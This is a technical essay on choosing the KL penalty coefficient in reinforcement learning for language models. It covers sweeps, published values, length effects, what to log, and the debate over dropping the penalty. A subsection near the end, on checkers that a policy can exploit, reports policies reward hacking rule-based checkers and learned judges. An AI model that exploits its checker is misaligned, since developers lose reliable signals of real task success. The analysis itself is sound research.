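In a sweep, developers train the same model several times with different values of β and compare the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a sweep for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The main models were trained with a β of 0.02.

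"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested whether a stronger penalty could restore the scores that reinforcement learning had lowered on public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD. In a sweep on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained model as the reference, even a β of 2 did not fully restore these scores, and the reward on validation prompts fell considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better. A sweep can therefore fail to find a β that meets all of a developer's goals.

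Plotting reward against KL is more informative than plotting it against β, because the same β can lead to different divergences. Ziegler and colleagues made such a plot for their artificial sentiment reward and added the theoretical optimum, which they estimated by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After training on 2 million continuations, their policies were still well below the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. In a sweep of short runs, results for different values of β may therefore differ partly because some runs are closer to convergence than others.

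For a 0/1 reward, the best possible curve follows from the formula for the price of success. For the prompt that the reference solves 10% of the time, the minimum divergence is:

| Success rate | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 |
| 99% | 2.22 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

Once several runs have reached nearly 100%, a developer cannot use the training reward to choose between them, although their divergences may differ a lot. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for four training algorithms. On a test set of 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 57.0% and 58.0%, while their measured KL ranged from 0.069 to 0.151. At 7 billion parameters, the model with the lowest KL (0.078) had the highest accuracy, 76.2%, and the GRPO model had a KL of 0.172 and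 an accuracy of 73.2%. The paper compares algorithms rather than values of β, and its models were far from saturated on the test. Still, the results show that two models can be about equally accurate at very different distances from the reference. To choose β for a run that will saturate, a developer needs some other measurement, such as accuracy on held-out problems or the quality of the text.

### Small constants, schedules and separate values by domain

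Many developers of reasoning models skip the sweep and use 0.001, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Euston* (2026) uses it to train an 8-billion-parameter model against mathematical sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim. The paper calls this value low and says it gives the model considerable freedom to move away from the reference, so a separate test of general ability is essential. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.001 when it trains on GSM8K. Both papers used the open-source training library verl, as did Brantley and colleagues, so the shared value may come from habit as much as from tuning.

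Brantley and colleagues actually use two coefficients, for different purposes. Their method first estimates the best achievable value of the penalised objective for each prompt, from eight responses by the reference model:

$$\hat V = \beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} e^{r_i/\beta}\right).$$

They set β to 0.5 to estimate $\hat V$. With one correct response in eight, the estimate is 0.29, and with four in eight it is 0.72. At β = 0.001, both estimates would be almost exactly 1, so the formula could no longer separate easy prompts from hard ones. They use 0.001 to train the policy, so that the penalty restricts it less as it learns to increase the reward. Anyone who copies a coefficient from a paper should check which formula it belongs to.

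A declining schedule lowers β during training to keep the policy close to the reference while it learns the basics of the task and to give it more freedom later. For a prompt that the reference solves 1% of the time, the optimal success rate is 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1, so a schedule that lowers β through this range gradually stops limiting success on such prompts.

For a run that saturates, however, this timing is questionable, because β is smallest when the reward has stopped correcting the policy on most prompts. That suits developers who see the late penalty as a hindrance, but not those who rely on it to limit drift among correct responses. If Adam rescales the penalty's gradient as inferred in the previous section, lowering β to a small positive number may not much weaken the pull toward the reference model late in training. Only a schedule that ends at exactly zero would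 reliably remove that pull.

β can also differ between kinds of prompt. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance in mathematics. The passage gives no coefficients and presents this as an observation from practice. It matters for DeepSeek because the recipe combines reasoning, agent tasks and general alignment in a single stage of reinforcement learning. For reasoning and agent tasks, rules determine the main reward, while a language model with a list of criteria scores the general tasks.

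This division fits the penalty's original purpose of guarding against errors in a learned reward. Setting β to zero for mathematics prompts also stops saturated mathematics groups from pulling the shared weights toward the reference. The penalty on the general prompts still acts on those weights, so it may indirectly change how the model solves mathematics problems.

### Published coefficients

The values below span two orders of magnitude.

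| Source | Model | Reward | Placement of the penalty | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Learned, with variance 1 | Reward | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Learned, with variance 1 | Reward | 0.03 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 1.3 to 175 billion parameters | Learned | Reward, token by token | 0.02 |
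| *DeepSeekMath* | 7 billion parameters | Learned | Loss | 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero and first stage of R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Rules | Loss | 0.001 |
| Brantley and colleagues, policy training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 0 or 1 | Inside a squared-error loss | 0.001 |
| *Euston* | 8 billion parameters | 0 or 1 | Loss | 0.001 |
| open-instruct, a training library, according to Lambert | Any | Any | Loss | 0.05 |

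The coefficients used with verifiable rewards are 20 to 100 times smaller than those used with learned rewards, probably in part because verifiable rewards are trusted more. But the coefficients are in different units, so this ratio does not show how much weaker the penalty needs to be. *DeepSeekMath* also shows that GRPO on mathematics problems does not always use a rule-based reward.

### Why the same number can mean different things

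β is a price per nat, so its meaning depends on what one unit of reward is worth. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a variance of 1 on the original model's samples, so their β of 0.1 means that one nat costs a tenth of a standard deviation. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, a difference in reward stands for the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to another. At their β of 0.02, it takes 50 nats to cancel one unit of reward, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. With a 0/1 reward, one unit is the whole difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

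The scale of the reward is sometimes unknown. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reward comes from the difference between two versions of a teacher model's log-probabilities. Its size depends on the teacher's own reward and the β used in its training, which the student's developers cannot observe. The paper concludes that no single coefficient suits every pair of teacher and student. Its controller therefore adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of the average reward, without a KL target.

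GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the scale of the reward but, as in Mroueh's recursion, makes the strength of the penalty depend on the success rate. A β of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.02 against the raw reward when half of the responses are correct, and to 0.013 when seven of eight are. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same β would be two to three times as strong in these groups.

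Dividing by the standard deviation matters even more when the reward has several parts. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the target language, to reduce language mixing. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct and this share varies between 0.98 and 1. The standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it turns differences of one or two hundredths into full-sized advantages. So when accuracy saturates, the language reward may dominate the update before the KL penalty does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also rewards language consistency and penalises length, but without this division such differences would stay small, and the KL penalty could more easily have a comparable effect.

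The effect of β also depends on where the penalty is applied. When the penalty is part of the reward, GRPO's standardisation cancels β in all-correct groups, as shown earlier. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so β does not cancel in this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes putting the penalty in the reward as traditional for PPO.

GRPO averages both the KL penalty and the reward term over the tokens in a response. This divides both gradients by the response's length, so their ratio within that response does not change. At β = 0.04, a divergence of 0.05 nats per token contributes 0.002 to the loss whatever the response's length. That looks negligible beside an advantage of 1, but the averaging has not weakened the penalty relative to the reward term. If an implementation averages one term and sums the other, the effective β changes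 by a factor equal to the number of tokens.

Finally, two papers can use the same coefficient but penalise distance from different models. The GRPO baseline in the small-scale experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* has a β of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but it penalises distance from the policy that produced the current batch of responses. The paper reports that GRPO collapsed without this term when the only reward came at the end of a response. This shows that limiting each step helps in that setup, but it is little evidence about a penalty toward a model from the start of training.

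### Response length and a penalty in the reward

A KL penalty in the reward adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer responses tend to incur a larger penalty. An average difference of 0.05 nats per token between the policy and the reference is moderate. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for 24-token continuations, which is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

| Response length (tokens) | Total KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.02 | Cost at β = 0.001 |
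|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 32,768 | 1,638 | 33 | 1.6 |

At β = 0.02, the penalty on a 1,000-token response equals the reward for a correct answer. On a 10,000-token solution the penalty is ten times the reward, so a short wrong answer would score better than a long correct one. Ouyang and colleagues limited responses to about 1,000 tokens, so they never applied their coefficient to responses as long as those of later reasoning models. The last row is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's initial length limit, which DeepSeek later doubled. At the initial limit, the penalty would have exceeded the reward for a correct answer even with β = 0.001 if DeepSeek had put the penalty in the reward.

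After the task reward saturates, a KL penalty summed over tokens favours shorter answers. At 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.001, correct responses of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens receive penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, so the shorter one scores 0.2 higher even though the task reward is the same. If GRPO then standardises the totals, it ranks an all-correct group largely by length. A developer might conclude from the shorter responses that the model had become more efficient, when the penalty was rewarding brevity.

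Assuming a constant KL per token is a simplification. A long response can have a small total KL, because the reference may assign most of its tokens the same probability as the policy does. The minimum divergence for always solving the 10% prompt is 2.3 nats, however long the solutions are. But in practice, updates also change the probabilities of many tokens that don't affect success, and these small differences add up over thousands of tokens.

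A KL penalty in the loss mostly avoids this effect. It compares the policy with the reference model at each token, given the text so far, and doesn't account for how that token affects the divergence later in the response. It therefore doesn't directly reward the policy for stopping early, though it can still shorten responses indirectly if the reference model would have ended them sooner.

### What to log

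KL, the share of zero-variance groups, the gradients of the reward and penalty terms, and held-out accuracy can together show whether the penalty is starting to dominate training, though no single one of them is enough.

Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. A curve that levels off is weak evidence about the penalty. He describes a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β set to zero, in which the KL rose and then wandered while the reward kept climbing. A sustained fall in KL while the training reward stays flat is more suspicious. Logging both the total KL per response and the average per token helps, because a change in response length can change the total even when the average stays the same. If the developer replaces the reference during training, the KL drops to zero at that point,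 which is harmless.

The share of zero-variance groups measures how often the reward gives no gradient. Developers should compute it from the task reward alone, because small additional rewards for language or length keep the total rewards from being exactly equal, and a count based on totals could stay near zero even in a fully saturated run. They should also count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, since a rising share can mean either that the model has mastered the prompts or that it has stopped solving them.

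A developer can compare the reward term and the penalty directly by computing their gradients separately on the same batch, with β included in the penalty. This requires extra computation, but once every 50 steps or so is enough. The norms, or lengths, of the two gradients show which is larger, and the angle between them shows whether they conflict. If they are equally large and point in opposite directions, the run is near a balance. If the reward's gradient has nearly vanished and the penalty's has not, the penalty determines the update. Because Adam rescales gradients, the ratio of the two norms is more informative than either norm alone. Sampling noise alone can also make a gradient large, which the developer can check for by splitting the batch in half and seeing whether both halves give a similar direction.

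If the norm of the whole gradient rises in a run with a high reward, that is a reason to check for reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a larger language model as the judge. The gradient norm rose when the policy began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. If the penalty were taking over, the reward's share of the gradient would shrink instead.

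Held-out accuracy shows whether any of this harms the model. The training reward can look steady despite the sawtooth pattern described earlier, and prompts outside the training set do not get the reward's corrections. *Euston*'s separate test of general ability covers damage that held-out mathematics problems would miss. Some combinations of signs are easier to interpret than others:

| KL from the reference | Reward gradient | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation |
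|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Large | Rising | The model is still learning |
| Flat | Near zero | Flat | The reward has saturated and little else is changing |
| Falling | Near zero | Falling | The penalty is undoing some of the learning |
| Falling | Near zero | Flat | The penalty is reversing drift among correct responses |
| Rising | Near zero | Falling | Noise, or a faulty penalty gradient as in Raschka's run |

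These explanations remain guesses until someone tests them by changing β. The most direct test is to save the model when the signs appear and train it twice from that point, once with the same β and once with β = 0, using the same prompts in the same order. Both runs should keep Adam's running averages, since resetting them would change the step sizes. If accuracy falls only in the run with the penalty, the penalty is the likely cause, although a few repeats with different random seeds are needed to rule out chance.

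## The case for dropping the penalty in reasoning training

Many developers of reasoning models set β to zero so they don't have to choose a coefficient. Training then needs no reference model, and a group in which every response is correct no longer contributes a gradient. The developers mainly argue that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

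Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The penalty was meant to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is valid, but an answer check is not limited to such a region. They conclude that developers can remove the KL term, which saves memory and computation and may also improve performance.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" sets the KL coefficient β to zero in all its experiments. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. This shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but the paper includes no matching run with it, so the same recipe might have done just as well at β = 0.001.

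### How far a reasoning model has to move

*DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning must move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, makes a similar argument. Mistral observes that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty, and removes the term entirely.

These claims are different and hard to reconcile. If the policy moves far from the reference model despite the penalty, the penalty was not stopping it from learning, and removing the term mainly saves computation. If the penalty does hold the policy back, removing it may raise the scores, but it also allows any other changes the penalty was preventing.

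Long reasoning may also not require a large divergence. Suppose the reference model writes a successful long solution to some problem only once in a million attempts. A policy that always writes one needs a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which carries a penalty of 0.014 units of reward at β = 0.001. That penalty is small enough that the best policy under the full objective would still write successful solutions. Much larger divergences come from small changes to thousands of tokens, and many of those changes may be unrelated to success.

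The case for dropping a small penalty on these grounds therefore has to be about its effect on training, not on the optimum. The penalty opposes every change away from the reference model, before training has shown which changes are useful. That might slow learning or stop it early, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The cost of the reference model

The penalty requires keeping a frozen reference model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64. The reference model must also process every sampled response to compute its log-probabilities. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the arithmetic of an update. It adds a smaller share to the time of the whole run, because generating long responses often takes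 most of that time.

Mistral considers the overhead of the reference model unjustified. The overhead is smaller for developers who train only a LoRA adapter, since they can switch the adapter off and use the underlying model as the reference without storing a second copy. In either case, avoiding the overhead is a good reason to drop a penalty that does nothing useful, but not one that prevents a failed run.

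### Runs with and without the penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model using PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared runs with the KL penalty in the loss, with the penalty in the reward, and with no penalty. The run with no penalty had the highest average score across MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and its responses grew longest. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. In a separate experiment on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, training was also most stable without a KL term in the loss.

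Hu and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not discuss how they depend on β. A penalty that is too strong would slow any run, so the comparison is much less informative than a sweep that included very small coefficients. A penalty in the reward can be expected to shorten responses, since its total grows with the number of tokens. But responses were also shorter with the penalty in the loss, which does not directly favor shorter ones.

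Their larger model invites another comparison. DeepSeek had trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with its own R1-Zero recipe:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many training steps. But the two runs also differ in algorithm and data, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the speedup came from leaving out the penalty. The table does show that a reasoning model can be competitive without the penalty.

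Their 32-billion-parameter model also scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3 for the base model. Training on mathematics and reasoning without a penalty therefore did not reduce general knowledge as measured by this test. Mistral similarly reports that reinforcement learning on text maintained or improved instruction following, function calling, and image understanding.

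*DAPO* lists the gain from each of its changes but has no entry for the penalty. Ordinary GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, and five changes raised this to 50%. The last change, dynamic sampling, brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. It removes groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong. Such groups evidently hurt training even without a penalty, probably because they leave fewer useful responses in each batch. A developer who saw learning slow down as the reward saturated could easily blame the penalty for a problem that would have occurred without it.

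### The Skywork ablation

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to showing the penalty dominate training. The starting model, which was also the reference, was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It already reasoned at length because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on reasoning examples.

He and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, they included the penalty in the loss with a β of 0.001. From the resulting checkpoint, they started two second-stage runs with a limit of 16,000 tokens, one with β still at 0.001 and one with β at zero. The other settings were the same, including batches of 256 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.

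With β = 0.001, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving significantly once the policy had become very similar to the reference. He et al. concluded that the penalty was pulling the policy back toward the reference, and they set β to zero in every training stage of their released models.

The same coefficient had allowed the policy to move away from the reference model during the first stage, because there was divergence to lose later. The balance between the reward and the penalty must therefore have changed. Saturation is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the experiment does not isolate it.

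The Skywork recipe works against saturation. At the start of each stage it discards the prompts that the model always solved in the previous stage, and during training it excludes groups without a reward gradient. He and colleagues explain that such groups add nothing to the reward term but can still feed the KL term, which increases its relative weight and may make training unstable. Their filter should have removed most of this effect, which is the mechanism described earlier. If the filter was working in this experiment, the KL term's pull became dominant on prompts that still provided a reward gradient.

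The formula that He and colleagues give for the experiment sums the reward term over the mixed groups only, but the KL term over all prompts in the batch, and divides both by the number of tokens in the mixed groups. This may just be a slip in the notation. If the code did the same, however, all-correct groups still affected the weights through the KL term. In that case, if half of the groups had no reward signal and responses were of similar length, the penalty would have been twice its nominal strength, β.

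The longer token limit may also have contributed. The recipe normally starts with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which trains the model to be brief. In the first stage for a related 7-billion-parameter model, the average response on AIME 2024 shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. With the limit raised to 16,000, longer responses could earn more reward again, and the reference model already wrote long ones. So the reward and the penalty may both have pushed the model toward longer responses for a while. This could explain why the model returned to the reference so easily, but not why accuracy then stalled.

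Adam's rescaling of small gradients may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This rescaling gives the penalty full-sized steps only where the reward gradient has almost disappeared, and mixed groups kept supplying a reward gradient. The penalty could still have dominated the updates to weights for which that gradient was very small.

The accuracy result is less certain than the fall in KL. He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so random sampling alone gives each accuracy measurement a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. They also compared only two runs of one model. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a β of 0.001, which many developers consider nearly harmless, can undo most of a policy's movement away from the reference model.

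Repeating the experiment with different shares of solved prompts and a fixed token limit could separate the explanations. A third run with the first-stage checkpoint as its reference would show whether the trouble came from using any penalty or from using one toward an outdated model.

### Decisive tokens in an addition task

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied the tokens on which the penalty hinders learning. They trained a small GPT-2 (85 million parameters) to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct result.

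The model made most of its errors on a few tokens. When copying an eight-digit number, for example, it had to write a comma and continue at a point where its earlier training had taught it to close the bracket. A mistake there almost always made the answer wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues call these "critical tokens" and found that the pretrained model was much less certain about them than about other tokens. During reinforcement learning with an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice on these tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level. They consider the penalty the likely cause.

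The coefficient in this experiment was 5, so the result is not evidence that even small penalties restrict exploration, as some accounts claim. The pretrained model solved 48.8% of problems in which both numbers had eight digits. If the code applied the coefficient to the 0/1 reward without rescaling, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of success by only $e^{1/5}$, or about 1.22, which raises the success rate to about 54%. In that case, it is unsurprising that the critical tokens fell back. A coefficient of 0.001 has no comparable effect on the optimum.

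Despite their paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues also kept a form of the penalty. They multiplied it at each token by the reference model's certainty, a number between 0 and 1, raised to a high power. With an exponent of 150, a certainty of 0.999 leaves 86% of the penalty in place, while a certainty of 0.87 leaves less than a billionth. The penalty therefore keeps the trained model close to the reference model where the reference is highly certain, and almost disappears where it is less so. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the ordinary penalty.

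Performance was best with an exponent of 500, showed early signs of instability at 1,000 and dropped drastically at 10,000. An exponent that high removes most of the penalty even where the reference is quite certain, so this result argues against dropping the penalty in this setup. The task is very small and the pretrained model was unusually confident, so the numbers probably don't carry over to large models. But the idea behind the method is attractive, because a reasoning model may also need to change its behaviour at only a few points in a long response.

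### Current practice

Developers disagreed about dropping the penalty even in the first months after DeepSeek-R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as further recipes that omit the penalty. The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept it and reported substantial improvements.

In 2026, some recipes still use small KL coefficients such as 0.001, while others set the coefficient to zero. In TMax, the recipe for terminal agents that Lambert discusses, the developers accepted more severe collapses in exchange for a higher reward. This makes sense for a team that can restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. But some runs have collapsed without a penalty, so a team that has the budget for only one long run may reasonably accept a slightly lower reward for more stability.

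Whether a recipe "uses KL" can also depend on whether the question is about regularisation in general or a penalty toward a fixed reference model. Hu and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, alongside DeepSeek-R1 as a model trained with KL-based regularisation. But the KL term in Kimi k1.5 measures the distance from the policy at the start of the current training iteration, so it slows each round of updates without exerting a lasting pull toward the model from the start of reinforcement learning.

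### Limits on each update

Most recipes without a reference model still limit how far the policy can move from the sampling policy, the version of the model that produced the current batch. *DAPO* and *Magistral* do this by clipping. For a token with a positive advantage, *DAPO* removes the incentive to raise its probability once that probability has risen 28% since sampling. *Magistral* keeps this limit between 26% and 28%. Both set the limit higher than the usual 20% so that rare but useful tokens can become common sooner.

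Because the limit resets with each batch, it does little to contain drift over a whole run. A token's probability can rise from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds if it grows by 28% each round.

Another weakness of clipping is that it relies on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 1.3% exceeds the limit, although the divergence is only about 0.0004 nats if we group all other tokens together. Lowering it from 90% to 73% stays within the usual 20% limit for decreases, yet the divergence is about 0.12 nats, nearly 300 times as large. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) therefore limits an estimate of the divergence instead.

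Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. IcePop discards the tokens for which the difference is too large.

These limits matter more when generation and training run at the same time. Mistral's system sends new weights to the generators without waiting for them to finish, so a single response may contain parts written by several versions of the model. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model for coding agents, also describes asynchronous training, in which the model learns continuously from long interactions. The policy may have changed considerably by the time a response generated this way reaches the trainer.

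The opposite approach is to update only once on each batch. Hu and colleagues do this for the policy, so it is still identical to the sampling policy when the optimiser computes the gradient. Every ratio is therefore 1 and clipping never takes effect, which leaves the learning rate as the main limit on the step. Their training was still stable without a KL term or an entropy bonus. He and colleagues had similar success with a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 such steps. When they made two or four updates per batch instead, the model's output lost variety much faster and its test scores were worse. At least in these two setups, fresh data provided the stability that others expect from the penalty.

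After saturation, it matters whether training limits each update or pulls the policy toward a reference. Without a penalty, a batch of all-correct groups produces no gradient, so the policy stops changing once Adam's running averages have faded. (An entropy bonus would still act, and He and colleagues warn that it can gain weight in the same way as the KL term.) The policy keeps what it has learned on those prompts, along with any odd habits it has picked up. Training on the unsolved prompts can also still change the responses to the solved ones, with no term to restore them.

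Mistral dealt with one such habit separately. In preliminary runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in its responses. The text was coherent, but users would not want it. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. The model then rarely mixed languages, and it maintained its performance on reasoning tasks. A targeted reward is more precise than a KL penalty because it leaves the model free to change in every other respect. However, someone first has to notice the problem and find a way to measure it.

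### Checkers that a policy can exploit

One objection to dropping the penalty is that a policy can also exploit a rule-based checker. A check can measure something accurately and still miss much of what the developers want. Unit tests, for example, cover only some inputs. The more widely a policy explores, the more likely it is to find a response that passes without solving the problem.

Hu and colleagues go further than Liu and colleagues, and overstate the case, when they claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for reward hacking. He and colleagues saw what they regard as a form of reward hacking in a run with a rule-based checker and no KL penalty. In that run, the share of responses cut off at the length limit kept rising after they had stopped counting such responses as failures.

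The best reply from those who drop the penalty is that a small one would do little to prevent exploits. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a thousand attempts, and the policy has learned to produce it every time. The divergence is then 6.9 nats, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.007, while the exploit earns a full unit of reward. For the exploit to score no better than a response that earns no reward, β would have to be about 0.14. At that value, the penalty would be just as large for a legitimate solution that the reference model finds once in a thousand attempts. The KL divergence depends on how rare a response is under the reference model, not on whether it is legitimate, so on this view it makes more sense to repair the checker.

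This reply works when the exploit is the policy's only way to earn the reward. When honest solutions also pass the check, both earn the same reward, and even a very small penalty makes it optimal to keep the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and exploits the check 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy uses the exploit in about 1% of its successes. With β at zero, every ratio is equally good, so whichever of the two happens to take over during training can stay.

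## The case for a small penalty toward a reference that is updated

Some developers keep a small KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They argue that the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and prevents training from collapsing, and that it starts to hold the policy back only because the reference gets out of date.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training

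NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this approach. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards. They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value.

The NVIDIA researchers worried mainly about entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When it falls too far, the responses in a group become nearly identical and GRPO has little to compare. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delayed the fall. They then compared plain GRPO without a penalty to three remedies: a KL penalty with a β of 0.0001, the higher upper clipping limit from *DAPO*, and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to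 hold entropy near a target. All three helped to some degree.

The final recipe combines the penalty with the higher clipping limit, but the comparison did not test them together. The comparison shows that a small penalty helps plain GRPO, but not how much the penalty adds once the clipping limit is higher. In theory, even a tiny penalty can preserve variety, because it favours the reference's mix of correct responses.

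According to *Scaling Up RL*, the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss" as training continues, making the policy change less and less. The remedy is a hard reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's running averages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, states more confidently that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL suppresses the useful signal.

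The size of the two terms is a reason to be cautious about this diagnosis. Leaving out the factors that come from clipping, the survey gives the weight on each sampled token as

$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the fraction compares the two models' probabilities for that token. If the policy finds the token more likely than the reference does, the penalty's part lies between 0 and −β. In a group of 16 with rewards of 0 and 1 and at least one of each, the smallest advantage is 0.26, about 2,600 times as large as a β of 0.0001. To match it, the penalty needs a sampled token that the reference finds about 2,600 times as likely as the policy does. At this β, then, the penalty can dominate only through rare tokens of this kind, or by pushing steadily in one direction while the reward's pushes mostly cancel out.

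All-correct groups also can't explain the growing drag, because NVIDIA filtered out prompts on which every response succeeded or every response failed. If the KL term came to dominate, it did so while responses to the same prompt still received different rewards.

The training consisted of eight runs, each continuing from earlier ones:

| Run | Main change | Reported course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
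| 2 | Hard reset, same setup | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length rose |
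| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Only in the second run of *Scaling Up RL* did NVIDIA reset without also changing the data, the reward or the group size. When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores kept improving. This is the paper's best evidence for resets, but the reset also cleared the optimiser's averages, which alone may have restored stability. NVIDIA also tended to reset when scores had just fallen or stalled, and scores measured at a low point often recover somewhat even without a reset.

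NVIDIA used resets for two problems, and a reset's effect on each needs a different explanation. If progress stalls because the penalty is too strong, a new reference removes the pull. But NVIDIA also reset when the KL divergence suddenly spiked, which means the policy was moving away quickly despite the penalty. A new reference then removes the little restraint the penalty provided, so if the reset helps, the fresh optimiser is the more likely reason.

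The final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% on mathematics (15.7% in the paper's detailed results), 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the starting model consistently put its answers in a box instead of the required tags. These figures measure the effect of the whole recipe, including the new data and the changes to the reward.

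NVIDIA also argues that one reason developers give for dropping the penalty, that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote coherent long solutions, so staying near the reference preserved that ability.

The reply is reasonable, but the starting model cannot be the whole explanation. Skywork's developers started with a larger model from the same family and still dropped the penalty, after a penalty ten times as strong had pulled their policy back to an old reference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and kept the penalty. The runs that kept it successfully over thousands of steps used a reference that was updated during training, which may matter more than the starting model.

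### A collapse without the penalty

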